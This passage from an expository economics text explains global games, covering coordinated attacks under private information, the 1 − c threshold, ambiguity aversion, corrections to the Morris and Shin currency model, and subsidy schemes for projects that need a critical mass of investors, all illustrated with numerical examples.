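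Wealth also changes between attacks, since a speculator who loses money in one enters the next poorer. Angeletos and colleagues, who study repeated attacks, deliberately leave this out to isolate the effect of information, but they acknowledge that wealth and liquidity may matter in real currency crises.

### When people cannot put a number on the odds

So far, we have assumed that each person assigns a definite probability to success. In real crises, people may have only a vague idea of the odds, which economists call ambiguity. In one standard theory, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, people consider a range of probabilities and judge each action by its lowest expected payoff within that range. Ui shows that the first step of the normalisation can then fail, because the probability that is worst for acting may not be the worst for staying out.

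In both games, acting pays 6 more than staying out on success and 4 less on failure, so a person who put the chance of success at exactly 0.5 would act in both. Suppose instead that the person believes only that the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and chooses the action with the higher worst-case average payoff. In the original game, acting averages 5 at worst, when the chance is 0.3, while staying out always pays 6, so the person stays out. In the second game, acting pays 12 on success and 10 on failure, which averages 10.6 at worst. Staying out pays 6 on success and 14 on failure, which averages 8.4 at worst, when the chance is 0.7, so the person acts. The choices are opposite because each time the person prefers the action whose payoff varies less.

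A constant payoff is therefore attractive in itself, and in a crowd, each person who chooses it gives the others more reason to do the same. In an example from Ui, investors gain 2 if a project succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. The project succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two-thirds of the investors take part. Conditions are good with probability one half. With no further information, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does. Then each investor gets a private signal that conditions are good or bad, without knowing its accuracy, which could be anywhere from worthless to perfect.

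An investor with a bad signal stays out for fear that it is accurate. An investor with a good signal also stays out, for fear that the signals are worthless. In that case, half of the others have received bad signals and will stay out, leaving too few investors for success. The only equilibrium is now that nobody invests. If everyone had known that the signals were worthless, both equilibria would have survived.

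Ui applies this to crises. News of doubtful reliability makes a currency attack less likely, because the safe action is not to attack, but makes a debt crisis more likely, because the safe action is not to renew. Ui also cites results by Felipe Iachan and Plamen Nenov that news people know to be imprecise makes a currency crisis more likely and has no effect in the standard debt model. Reducing both situations to a payoff of zero and a cost c would hide these differences.

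Ui uses the Thai crisis of 1997 as an example. Speculators began to attack the baht in November 1996, and the central bank spent foreign reserves to defend it while hiding the loss through forward sales of dollars, which are promises to deliver them later. Ui argues that fewer speculators attacked because they did not know the true level of reserves, and that the baht would have floated well before July 1997 if the central bank had disclosed it. That is plausible, but the episode does not show whether ambiguity or deception held speculators back. If they believed the published figures, they would have held back simply because the central bank looked strong.

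The theory also assumes that people are extremely cautious and consider only the worst case. Ui expects weaker effects under milder forms of ambiguity aversion.

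## How private information leads to a single threshold

If everyone knows θ, two outcomes are possible whenever θ is above 0 and at most 1. Either everybody acts and succeeds, or nobody acts. If each person instead has only a private estimate of θ, slightly too high or too low, and cannot see anyone else's, only one outcome is possible at each θ. The status quo falls if θ is at or below the attack threshold and holds if θ is above it. If people have no other information about θ, the attack threshold is exactly 1 − c, whatever the size of the errors.

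### Two equations

Each person sees a signal x = θ + σε. The error ε (epsilon) is drawn separately for each person from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the errors. The running example uses σ = 0.1, so about two-thirds of people see a signal within 0.1 of θ. Before the signals arrive, people consider every value of θ equally likely. No probability distribution is even over an infinite line, but Morris and Shin point out in *Global Games* that this assumption causes no problem if the calculation uses only the beliefs people hold after seeing their signals. Someone who sees x believes that θ follows a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation σ.

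A low signal suggests a weak status quo, so suppose that people act if their signal is below some cutoff x* and stay out otherwise. At a given θ, the share who act is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. This share falls as θ rises, while the share needed for success, θ itself, goes up. The two are equal at exactly one strength, the attack threshold θ*:

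Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ* (the critical-mass condition)

The cutoff must also suit the person who sees exactly x*. This marginal agent is indifferent between acting and staying out, so their chance of success must equal c. An attack succeeds if θ is at or below θ*, which gives

Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c (the indifference condition)

The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), and the indifference condition becomes Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = 1 − c. The critical-mass condition sets the left side equal to θ*, so θ* = 1 − c.

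In the running example c is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.6, and the critical-mass condition gives a cutoff signal of about 0.625. People with signals below the cutoff think success is more likely than the marginal agent does, so they act, and people with higher signals stay out. If θ is 0.5, about 90 percent of people act, although 50 percent would have been enough. If θ is 0.7, only 23 percent act, which is less than the 70 percent needed, and each of them gets 2 instead of the 6 they would have got by staying out.

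Raising the outside option from 6 to 8 raises c to 0.6 and lowers the threshold to 0.4. A status quo of strength 0.5 now survives, although the same change did not affect the range of possible outcomes when everyone knew θ. In terms of the original payoffs, the threshold is the success payoff minus the outside option, divided by the success payoff minus the failure payoff. Each extra point on the outside option therefore lowers the threshold by 0.1.

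The threshold does not depend on the size of the errors. If the errors are a tenth as large, the cutoff signal moves from 0.625 to about 0.603, but the status quo still falls at strengths of 0.6 and below. Everyone would gain if all acted at any strength up to 1, but the attack fails between 0.6 and 1, so the single outcome is not always a good one.

### What the marginal agent believes

The result does not require normally distributed errors. The marginal agent's signal is x* = θ + σε, where ε is the agent's error. Others act if their signals are below x*, meaning their errors are below ε. The share of others who act is therefore the marginal agent's percentile among the errors. For example, if 30 percent of others have lower errors than the marginal agent, 30 percent act.

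A randomly chosen agent's error is equally likely to be at any percentile of the error distribution, and seeing the signal does not change this. A signal of 0.625 could come from a weak status quo and a high error or from a strong one and a low error, and since every θ was equally likely beforehand, there is no reason to favor either explanation. The others who act are those with lower errors than the marginal agent, who therefore considers every share of others acting, from none to all, equally likely. In symbols, if F is the distribution function of the errors and ε is the marginal agent's error, the share acting is F(ε), and the probability that F(ε) is at most z is z.

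The marginal agent has a uniform belief about the share who act. The attack succeeds if that share is at least θ*, so the agent puts the chance of success at 1 − θ*. The agent is indifferent if this chance equals c, so θ* = 1 − c for any distribution of errors.

Only the marginal agent has this belief. Someone who reads 0.5 expects about 81 percent of the others to act, and someone who reads 0.75 expects 19 percent. But Morris and Shin show that people can choose almost perfectly by pretending to be marginal. Each person estimates θ from their signal, supposes that every share of others acting is equally likely, and picks the better action. Morris and Shin call this action Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed giving equal probabilities to events one knows nothing about. In the running example, the shortcut means acting on any signal below 0.6, so only people with signals between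 0.6 and 0.625 choose wrongly, and this gap closes as the errors in the signals shrink. Morris and Shin offer the shortcut mainly as a tool for economists to find the outcome, not as an account of how people reason.

The same reasoning explains the cutoff of one half in the earlier two-person project, an example from Carlsson and van Damme in which investing pays r if the other person also invests and r − 1 if not. An investor whose signal is at the cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so investing pays r − ½ on average, and the result is the risk-dominant choice. With a crowd, a uniform belief about the share of people who attack replaces the even odds on one person. An attack that needs half of the crowd goes ahead when c is below one half, as does a project that needs both of two people.

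### How extreme cases settle the middle

The derivation assumed that people use a cutoff. Ruling out any equilibria in which they behave in a more complicated way takes a different argument, called iterated deletion of dominated strategies. The first round deletes every choice that would be a mistake whatever the others did. The second deletes every choice that would be a mistake given that nobody makes those first mistakes, and so on.

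If a person holds the most pessimistic belief, that nobody else will act, they expect the attack to succeed only if θ is at or below 0. People with signals below 0.025 think the chance of that is more than 0.4, so they act even on this belief. Everyone can work this out and count on those people to act. When θ is 0.135, 13.5 percent of people have signals below 0.025, just enough to bring down the status quo. An attack is therefore sure to succeed at any θ up to 0.135, and this is enough to make everyone with a signal below 0.16 act.

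The same reasoning also applies starting from high signals. Even if everyone else acted, the attack would fail at any θ above 1, so people with signals above 1.025 stay out. Without them, the attack fails at any θ above 0.90, and repeating the argument lowers both cutoffs further.

| Round | People with signals below this act | People with signals above this stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
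| 2 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Someone who reads 0.5 thinks there is less than one chance in three million that θ is at or below 0. Their decision still depends on that possibility, because each round of deletion relies on people with slightly lower signals, who in turn rely on people with slightly lower signals still. If everyone knew that θ could never be 0 or less, the deletion could not start from below, and nobody acting would remain an equilibrium at every strength. Morris and Shin describe this small possibility as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences. They note that Eric van Damme traced the idea to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which each side may strike first only because it fears that the other will.

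The argument requires people to reason through many rounds. After ten rounds, it still doesn't determine what those with signals between 0.55 and 0.67 should do, and smaller errors make it slower. With errors a tenth as large, the second round reaches a signal of only 0.025, instead of 0.16. Everybody must also know how the errors arise and trust everybody else to reason in the same way. The uniform belief leads to nearly the same choice with far less effort. Laboratory experiments are a better guide than the theory to whether people come close to that choice.

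### Which assumptions the result needs

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin prove the result for any game in which a crowd of identical people choose between two actions and the payoff difference satisfies five conditions. The table restates these conditions for an attack, where a high θ means a strong status quo.

| Condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Acting never becomes less attractive as more others act | Makes the most pessimistic and most optimistic beliefs the only ones to check in each round |
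| Acting never becomes more attractive as the status quo gets stronger | Makes a cutoff the best reply to a cutoff |
| With a uniform belief, the average payoff difference is zero at only one strength | Makes the two sides of the deletion meet |
| Acting is dominant at some low strengths, and staying out at some high ones | Gets the deletion started at both ends |
| Small changes in signals or beliefs change the average payoff difference only a little | Makes a person at the limit of the deletion exactly indifferent |

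The regime change game meets all five conditions. Its payoffs jump when the share acting reaches θ, but averaging over many possible shares smooths out the jump. With a uniform belief about that share, the average payoff difference at a strength θ between 0 and 1 is (1 − θ)(1 − c) − θc = 1 − θ − c, which is zero only at θ = 1 − c.

Morris and Shin's exact version assumes that people's payoffs depend on their own signals and that they know nothing about θ beforehand. If payoffs depend on θ itself and people start with some information about it, the cutoff approaches the same value as the signal errors shrink. There can again be several equilibria if public information is precise and private signals are less so. In *Speculative Attacks*, Heinemann and Illing (2000) extended the currency result to a broader class of error distributions and found that the outcome stays unique even if people can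 condition their choices on sunspots.

These conditions also limit how the outside option can vary. If staying out pays more when the status quo is strong, c rises with θ, and the threshold is still the one strength at which c(θ) = 1 − θ. If staying out pays less when the status quo is strong, a stronger status quo could make acting more attractive, and several strengths, or none, might satisfy that equation. If staying out pays more as more people act, acting may become less attractive as the crowd grows. Morris and Shin show that if this happens at the threshold, the cutoff rule is not an equilibrium for some distribution of errors. Part of their result survives under a weaker condition, which lets acting become less attractive as more people join, provided that it switches from worse than staying out to better only once. This version also restricts the distribution of errors, and it leaves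 open whether equilibria without a cutoff exist.

### The currency model and its correction

The currency model has the same structure, except that a successful attack earns less when the economy is stronger. Let θ be the strength of the economy, D(θ) the fall in the currency, t the fee, and a(θ) the share of speculators who must sell to break the fixed rate, which is larger in a stronger economy. If signals are very accurate, the marginal speculator's signal is practically equal to θ*. The uniform belief then gives a probability of 1 − a(θ*) that enough others sell, and the expected gain equals the cost when

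(1 − a(θ*)) × D(θ*) = t

Dividing by D(θ*) gives the earlier rule that, at the threshold, the share needed equals one minus the relative cost t/D, but here the share and the relative cost both depend on the economy.

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper gave a different condition, D(θ*) = 2t, on the reasoning that the marginal speculator thinks the government equally likely to give up and to hold on. Heinemann (2000) showed that this is right only if breaking the fixed rate takes exactly half of the speculators. The marginal speculator considers every strength within the margin of error equally likely, but the threshold is not generally in the middle of that range. If success needs 40 percent of speculators, an attack succeeds in the lowest 60 percent of the range. The mistake in the original proof was to treat the cutoff signal and the threshold as constants while the signal errors shrank, although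 both move. Morris and Shin accepted the correction in *Global Games*.

For example, if the share needed equals θ, the currency would fall by 10(1 − θ), and the fee is 3.6, then the correct condition is 10(1 − θ*)² = 3.6.

| | Correct threshold | Threshold from the 1998 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Reserves raise the share needed by 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| The fee rises from 3.6 to 4.9 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

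The 1998 formula leaves out the share of speculators needed for a successful attack, so extra reserves have no effect in it. Morris and Shin concluded that capital controls, which make it harder for speculators to raise enough money to succeed, would do little when speculators are well informed. Heinemann's correction reverses this conclusion.

In this model, foreign currency reserves can prevent an attack without being spent. In an economy with a strength of 0.35, speculators attack without the extra reserves but not with them. The reserves raise the share of speculators needed to break the fixed rate only from 35 to 55 percent, so it would still collapse if everyone attacked. They prevent the attack only by changing what speculators expect of one another. Morris and Shin mention a line of credit that Argentina had arranged with foreign banks as an example of such a measure. The result requires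 very accurate signals, since with larger errors some speculators attack even when the attack fails. It also doesn't account for what the reserves or the credit line cost.

With a single threshold, a tax on currency trades also has a definite effect. In the 1998 paper, Morris and Shin thought that a small tax would prevent many attacks only where the fall in the currency hardly depends on the state of the economy, and would do little where attacks threaten drastic effects. Heinemann found that a small tax can matter substantially even where such effects are possible, if the fee is small compared with the gain and the share of traders needed for an attack to succeed hardly depends on the economy.

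The threshold answers two complaints about the older theory of self-fulfilling crises. In a model with a threshold, weak economies have more crises than strong ones, and a crisis begins when the economy weakens past θ*. Morris and Shin also suggested in 1998 that news containing no important information about the economy could set off an attack if speculators interpret it differently and so lose their common knowledge that the fixed rate is sustainable. Their example is the rumours of political trouble in Chiapas before the Mexican crisis of 1994. This explanation is weaker than the theorem because it requires speculators to have had common knowledge beforehand, which Morris and Shin consider very hard to achieve.

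### Does the answer depend on the assumed information?

Economists still use the method to study policy. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026), a review for the German central bank, recommends it because it gives "precise, testable predictions" where the older models allow several outcomes. But this precision comes partly from assuming that people observe the true θ with small, independent errors. Other kinds of uncertainty, just as small, can lead to a different outcome.

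The best-known illustration is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. Suppose the investors in the two-investor project are Ann and Bob, who initially think the return r is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4. It is in fact 0.4, so both gain if both invest, but investing is not risk-dominant. Ann learns r. If it is 0.4, her computer sends Bob a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Half of all messages get lost, and a lost message ends the exchange.

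If r is −0.4, Ann doesn't invest and sends no message. If Bob hears nothing, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that r is −0.4, so he stays out. Suppose r is 0.4 and Ann gets no confirmation. Either her message or Bob's reply was lost, and she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it was her message. If it was, Bob stays out, so her average payoff from investing would be −0.27 even if he invests when his reply was lost. She therefore stays out too. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so neither ever invests.

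If the other possible return is 1.2 instead of −0.4, Ann invests at that return whatever Bob does. If Bob hears nothing, he thinks Ann is probably investing, so he invests. If Ann gets no confirmation, she expects a gain of at least 0.07, so she invests too. Both therefore always invest. After fifty messages, Ann and Bob know in either version that r is 0.4, that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers, so the versions differ only in a return that both have already ruled out.

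Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that this is a general problem. In games with finitely many players and actions, a slight change in beliefs can make any action that survives iterated deletion the only one to survive, even if the first thousand layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" stay almost the same. As Carlsson and van Damme had suggested, two outcomes are therefore possible only in a special case that a slight change in beliefs can remove. But a modeller who knows people's beliefs only approximately cannot tell which outcome a more exact description would leave. The modeller can safely predict only what holds for every action that survives deletion. In an attack game, this gives the same three ranges as in the common-knowledge case, with no prediction between 0 and 1.

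There are two ways to limit the theorem's implications without rejecting it. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the theorem relaxes every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which is often a more demanding test than necessary. This objection helps less in regime change games, where economists already assume that each action is dominant at some strengths of the regime. The other way is to ask how likely the alternative was from the start. In the e-mail game, a return of 1.2 has a probability of one half before any messages are sent. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that only the risk-dominant outcome can be selected if the alternative must be unlikely from the start, as in earlier work by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris. They prefer to compare beliefs as they stand, because most real situations had no earlier stage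 at which everyone agreed on the probabilities.

The most developed reply explains why small errors around θ select the outcome they do. In the e-mail game, someone who gets no answer always believes, with a probability of two-thirds, that the other person is one message behind and so closer to the extreme case. Because of this skew, what players do in the extreme case determines what they do at every later step. If only one message in ten got lost, the probability would be 53 percent, and Ann would no longer have to invest in the version where r might have been 1.2. The marginal agent in an attack game has no such skew, because she is equally likely to stand anywhere in the crowd.

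Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, call a person's view of where they stand in the crowd a rank belief. They compare it to a student with a high mark wondering whether they placed high in the class or the test was just easy. In their investment game, if players consider every rank equally likely, then at any strength where neither action is dominant, the only reasonable choice is to act if c plus the critical share is below 1 and to stay out otherwise. This is the 1 − c result without signals or errors, and it partly answers economists who had objected that nobody knows what the signals in these models stand for in real life. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, proved that there is a single outcome whenever people are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, nearly certain that everyone else is too, and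 so on. They argue that this condition drives the selection results in the literature.

Muhamet Yildiz co-wrote both the objection and the reply, and the two are compatible. The threshold of 1 − c holds if people think of themselves as typical and assume that everyone else does too. This assumption is easier to judge than a claim about the precision of signals, but an economist who applies the result to an actual crisis still has to defend it.

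*Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019) describes one situation in which nearly uniform rank beliefs are plausible. In the model, changes in each investor's return come partly from a shock that hits everyone and partly from private luck, and very large shocks are nearly always common ones. An investor with a moderate loss suspects that it is partly bad luck and expects others to have done better, so several outcomes may remain possible. After a very large loss, the investor assumes that everyone has been hit and has little idea whether others did better or worse. Rank beliefs are then nearly uniform, and investors keep investing only if that is the risk-dominant choice. A sudden fall in returns can therefore start a crisis at a level that investors would have tolerated if returns had reached it gradually.

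## Projects that need a critical mass of investors

Ten farmers could share a new water plant, but it will be built only if at least seven of them pay. In general, such a project has N possible investors and needs at least I of them to invest. Investor i pays a cost k_i (most papers write c_i) and gets a larger benefit b_i if the project succeeds. If too few invest, those who paid lose their money.

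An investor who stays out gets −x, as in Heijmans's two-person example. For a farmer, −x is the value of keeping the old well. This value is positive if the well is good and negative if it is running dry and will soon need expensive repairs. The value is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on what the others do, but nobody knows it exactly.

Suppose the cost is 5, the benefit is 8 and the old well is worth 0. A farmer then invests only if the chance of success is at least 5/8. If everyone knows all of this, the farmers may all invest and gain 3 each, or they may all keep their wells and gain nothing.

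### What the investors don't know

In Sákovics and Steiner's model, the outside option is still zero, but investors don't know the critical mass, which is the share of people who have to invest for the project to succeed. Each member of a large crowd gets an accurate private estimate of it. If investing costs 5 and success brings a benefit of 8, the threshold is 1 − 5/8, so projects that need up to 37.5 percent of the crowd go ahead and the rest fail for lack of investors.

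In Heijmans's model, everyone knows that the plant needs seven farmers out of ten, but each has only a private estimate of x, so the threshold is a value of x.

A successful project can be a mistake in only one of these two models. When only the critical mass is unknown, a successful project always leaves each investor 3 better off than staying out. Investing is wrong only if the project needs more investors than there are, and people never invest in such a project if the subsidy is no larger than their cost. Within that limit, a planner (a government or other body that pays subsidies) can waste money but cannot cause a bad investment. When the outside option is unknown, the old wells may be worth more than 3, and then the farmers should keep them even though the plant would succeed.

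An unknown running cost for the plant would have the same effect, because it too could make joint success worse than staying out.

### The smallest equal subsidy

Suppose the planner wants the farmers to build the plant whenever x is above 0, and offers the same subsidy s to everyone who invests. The planner must announce s before anyone learns x.

The subsidy must be just enough for the marginal farmer, whose estimate of x is exactly 0. By the uniform belief, this farmer thinks that any number of the nine others, from none to all, is equally likely to invest. The plant succeeds if six, seven, eight or nine of them do, which is four cases out of ten. Investing therefore pays 8 × 0.4 − 5 + s on average, and staying out pays 0, so s is 1.8. Paying all ten farmers costs 18. The general formula, for a whole number I, is

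s_i = k_i − b_i × (N − I + 1)/N

The +1 is there because the farmer's own investment counts towards the seven, but the +1 hardly matters in a large group. If the plant needed 700 farmers out of 1,000, the subsidy would be about 2.6, the same as in a group so large that no one person's investment affects the outcome.

A subsidy of 1.8 would not persuade a farmer who expected to invest alone, because that farmer would still lose 3.2. The subsidy works through the same round-by-round reasoning that determines the attack threshold. Here, that reasoning starts from wells so bad that keeping them costs more than 3.2.

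The September 2023 version of Heijmans's paper gives a different general formula, which multiplies the benefit by n\*/N, where N − n\* is the smallest whole number greater than I. For ten farmers this gives a subsidy of 3.4. The formula conflicts with the paper's two-person example, in which both people must invest and the subsidy is k − b/2, as in the formula above. The proof adds up n\* + 1 equal terms but counts only n\* of them, and the definition of n\* leaves out another term when I is a whole number. The resulting error is at most 2b/N, so it matters for ten farmers but not for a thousand.

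The formula also requires that a farmer who stays out gains nothing from the others' success. But if most farmers stopped pumping groundwater, the remaining wells might improve. Suppose that staying out pays 2 when the plant succeeds without the farmer. This happens in three of the ten cases, because with exactly six other investors, the plant fails if the farmer stays out. The average gain from investing falls by 0.6, and the subsidy has to rise from 1.8 to 2.4. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied such effects in a general model of one principal who makes deals with many agents. When the principal commits to public offers, inefficiency arises because the deals with other agents affect what an agent gets by refusing.

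### When a subsidy is too large

With a subsidy of s, the farmers build the plant whenever the old wells are worth less than s − 1.8. They should build it whenever the wells are worth less than 3.

| Subsidy per farmer | They build if a well is worth less than | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | No plant when a well is worth between −1.8 and 3 |
| 1.8 | 0 | No plant when a well is worth between 0 and 3 |
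| 4.8 | 3 | None |
| 5.5 | 3.7 | A plant when a well is worth between 3 and 3.7 |

The best subsidy here is 4.8, the benefit when everyone invests (8) minus the average benefit under the uniform belief (3.2). It does not depend on the cost of the plant. Paying the farmers' whole cost of 5 is slightly too much, because they would then replace wells worth up to 3.2 with a plant that gives them 3. Heijmans concludes that planners who don't know which outcome is best should subsidise in moderation. The 4.8 also leaves out any cost of raising the money, which would be a reason to pay less.

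Heijmans supports this conclusion with the history of nuclear power. Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy preferred light-water reactors, and this early support helped them dominate the industry, although Heijmans says there is now compelling evidence that two rival designs were better. The example shows that early support can establish the wrong technology. It is weaker evidence about the size of subsidies, since a smaller payment to the same design might have had the same result.

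### Who should get the money

Economists have given very different answers to this question, and many start from the case in which everyone knows the payoffs. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what happens if a principal cannot steer people to the better equilibrium or must offer everyone the same contract. A principal who cannot steer people can use a method called divide and conquer, which ranks the investors and pays each just enough to invest if everyone earlier in the ranking invests and everyone later does not.

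For the water plant, each of the first six farmers needs a subsidy of 5, the whole cost of investing, because six investors are too few. The seventh completes the group, so that farmer and the last three each gain 3 without a subsidy. The planner therefore pays 30. If the planner can also charge for taking part, each of the last four will pay up to 3, and the net cost falls to 18.

| Scheme | Paid to each of six farmers | Paid to each of the other four | Total cost | Final gain per farmer |
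|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal subsidy | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18 | 4.8 |
| Divide and conquer without charges | 5 | 0 | 30 | 8 or 3 |
| Divide and conquer with charges | 5 | −3 | 18 | 8 or 0 |

Both totals are 18 because they come from the same sum. Suppose the farmers join one at a time. Judged by the state of the project when they join, the first six each lose 5 and the last four each gain 3, for a total loss of 18. Divide and conquer assigns each farmer a place in this order. Under the uniform belief, a farmer is equally likely to be in any place, so each needs a tenth of the total. This sum is an example of what game theorists call a potential, and one rule for choosing between equilibria is to pick the one with the highest potential. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proved for a large class of contracts that a ranked scheme is best under every rule more pessimistic than this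 one.

A later version of Heijmans's paper has a matching result. When investors are identical, the cost of a subsidy scheme that treats them equally approaches that of the cheapest discriminatory scheme as uncertainty about payoffs vanishes (Heijmans 2024, *Equity and Efficiency*). The planner can then choose between the schemes on other grounds, such as fairness or whether people will accept being charged. Heijmans and Suetens (2025), in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, tested the two approaches in experiments and found that subsidies based on risk dominance, the two-person counterpart of the uniform-belief rule, either raised coordination more or cost less.

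#### Investors who differ

Suppose a project needs both of two investors, and not investing pays 0. Ann has a cost of 5 and a benefit of 8, so she will invest only if she thinks Bob will invest with probability at least 0.625. Bob has a cost of 12 and a benefit of 20, so he needs a probability of at least 0.6 that Ann will invest. Sákovics and Steiner show that the two invest only if these required probabilities add up to no more than 1, so a subsidy must lower their sum by 0.225. Each unit of money given to Ann lowers her required probability by 1/8, while a unit given to Bob lowers his by only 1/20. The planner should therefore subsidize Ann, which costs 1.8, rather than Bob, which costs 4.5.

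When there are many investors, the same rule favours subsidising people whose investment counts for a lot and who gain little from success. Expecting others to invest does little to motivate these people, so subsidies work better for them. Those left without a subsidy gain more from success and so respond more strongly to that expectation. The ranking does not depend on investors' costs, the size of a group or the accuracy of its information. Sákovics and Steiner warn against the tempting policy of subsidising the people who are already closest to investing.

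Their evidence from shopping malls fits the rule. Large department stores get big discounts on rent. They attract customers for the other shops, but their own sales depend little on those shops. Sákovics and Steiner also cite a study of videoconferencing in an investment bank, in which Stephen Ryan and Catherine Tucker estimated that the best choice of first users would do nearly two-thirds better than the worst.

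Heijmans's rule would pay Ann 1 and Bob 2, a total of 3 instead of 1.8. Heijmans attributes the difference between the two papers to the planner's knowledge, since the planner knows that joint investment is best in only one of them. The example suggests another cause, which is that Heijmans requires everyone to switch at exactly the same estimate even when the estimates contain errors. Only payments of 1 and 2 achieve that. If the outside option is uncertain and the planner pays Ann 1.8 and Bob nothing, both still switch to investing very near x = 0 once their estimates are accurate enough. A planner who cares only about whether the project goes ahead can therefore use the cheaper scheme.

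#### Workers, unequal wealth and private offers

In 2004 Eyal Winter studied a manager who cannot see which workers make an effort and can reward them only if their joint project succeeds. Suppose effort costs each of two workers 1, and the project succeeds with a probability of 10 percent if neither works, 30 percent if one does and 90 percent if both do. The manager wants the only equilibrium to be the one in which both work. One worker needs a reward of 5, which makes effort worthwhile even if the other does not work. The second worker can rely on the first and needs only 1.67. Winter's main result is that identical workers get different rewards.

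Heijmans studies the same problem with uncertainty about the payoff of shirking. With the same numbers, the manager can then offer each worker a reward of 2.5. The marginal worker thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk, so on average effort raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. The payoff of not acting varies in both versions, because a worker who shirks still collects the reward if the project succeeds.

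Marina Halac, Elliot Lipnowski and Daniel Rappoport (2021) derived equal pay for identical workers in a model without uncertain payoffs. The manager makes private offers, so no worker knows their own place in the ranking. According to Heijmans, that result requires privacy, whereas Heijmans's own subsidies work only if everybody knows about them. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide and conquer can arise when offers are public, but not when they are private and a person who gets an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about the offers to others.

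In 2020, Halac, Ilan Kremer and Winter studied a firm raising money from richer and poorer investors. The firm doesn't know how much capital the project will need, and it pays investors only if the project succeeds. Under some conditions, the firm does best by offering larger investors a higher return per dollar, which increases inequality.

| Work | Who gets the money | Main assumptions behind the answer |
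|---|---|---|
| Segal; Bernstein and Winter | Early investors in a ranking, while later ones pay | Known payoffs; public offers that can differ; charges allowed |
| Winter | Everyone, but identical workers get different rewards | Known payoffs; hidden effort; rewards only for success |
| Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport | Everyone, with equal rewards for identical workers | As in Winter, but with private offers |
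| Halac, Kremer and Winter | In some cases, more per dollar for larger investors | Random capital requirement; payment only for success |
| Sákovics and Steiner | People with much influence and little to gain | Unknown critical mass; fixed outside option; no charges |
| Heijmans | Everyone, in part | Uncertain payoffs; public offers; one switching point for all |

### Paying only the people who hesitate

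All these schemes also pay people who would have invested anyway. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, propose a voluntary offer that such people turn down. The planner gives a subsidy to any investor who agrees to pay a tax if the project succeeds.

Suppose each farmer can invest 5 in a plant and receive 8 if it succeeds, or stay out and get 0. The farmers do not know the critical mass exactly. The planner offers investors 4.1 now in exchange for 5 if the plant succeeds. A farmer who accepts gains 2.1 if it succeeds and loses 0.9 if it fails. Farmers therefore stay out if they think the chance of success is below 30 percent, accept the offer if they think it is between 30 and 82 percent, and invest without the offer if they think it is higher.

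Since the marginal farmer now needs only a 30 percent chance of success, the plant goes ahead if it needs up to 70 percent of the crowd, compared with 37.5 percent before. An ordinary subsidy would have to pay every investor 2.6 to reach the same threshold. As the farmers' estimates become more accurate, fewer of them fall in the middle group, and the expected cost of the offer falls towards zero. In the limit, an offer with suitable terms can save every project that the whole crowd could complete.

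People with a guarantee against losses have less reason to manage their investment well. Another advantage of the offer over a general guarantee is that it protects only the few who accept it. However, the planner must be able to see who invests, so Shen and Zou do not recommend the scheme against currency attacks. The planner would also find it hard to judge the scheme by its results, because almost nobody accepts a very good offer or a very bad one.

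In *Coordinating Development Under Political Risk*, Zalke and Shadmehr design a similar programme for poorer countries, where fear of political trouble can make investors wait for one another. The programme guarantees a minimum return and takes back returns above a maximum, which again discourages applications from people who would invest without help.

### Large investors

Suppose now that the investors differ in size. One farmer owns enough land to count as four, six others count as one each, and the plant still needs seven shares. If the planner cannot charge anyone, divide and conquer costs 15, half as much as with ten equal farmers. The planner pays three small farmers their whole cost. The large farmer, whose four shares complete the seven, then joins, and the remaining three follow. The large farmer gets no money because one decision replaces four, so there is less to coordinate.

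A large investor also changes what the small investors in a crowd expect. Suppose the large investor controls 20 percent of the money and knows the critical mass exactly, while the small investors have slightly inaccurate estimates. The large investor joins whenever doing so would make the project succeed. Small investors can therefore count on that 20 percent whenever it could decide the outcome, and are uncertain only about the other 80 percent. If λ (lambda) is the large investor's share, the threshold rises from 1 − c to 1 − c(1 − λ). With c at 0.625 and λ at 0.2, it rises from 37.5 to 50 percent of the crowd. It would rise by the same amount if the large investor had promised to invest, and by less if the large investor were poorly informed.

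The best-known model of this kind is in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004), by Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Morris and Shin. The title refers to George Soros, the most famous of the speculators who sold the British pound in 1992. Sákovics and Steiner cite the model as an explanation of why large traders like Soros have a large influence on many small ones. Their own model lacks this effect because everyone in it is small.

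A public institution can play the same part in a useful project. Sákovics and Steiner point out that the International Monetary Fund has little money compared with the investment it hopes to influence, so its loans have to work mainly by changing private investors' beliefs.

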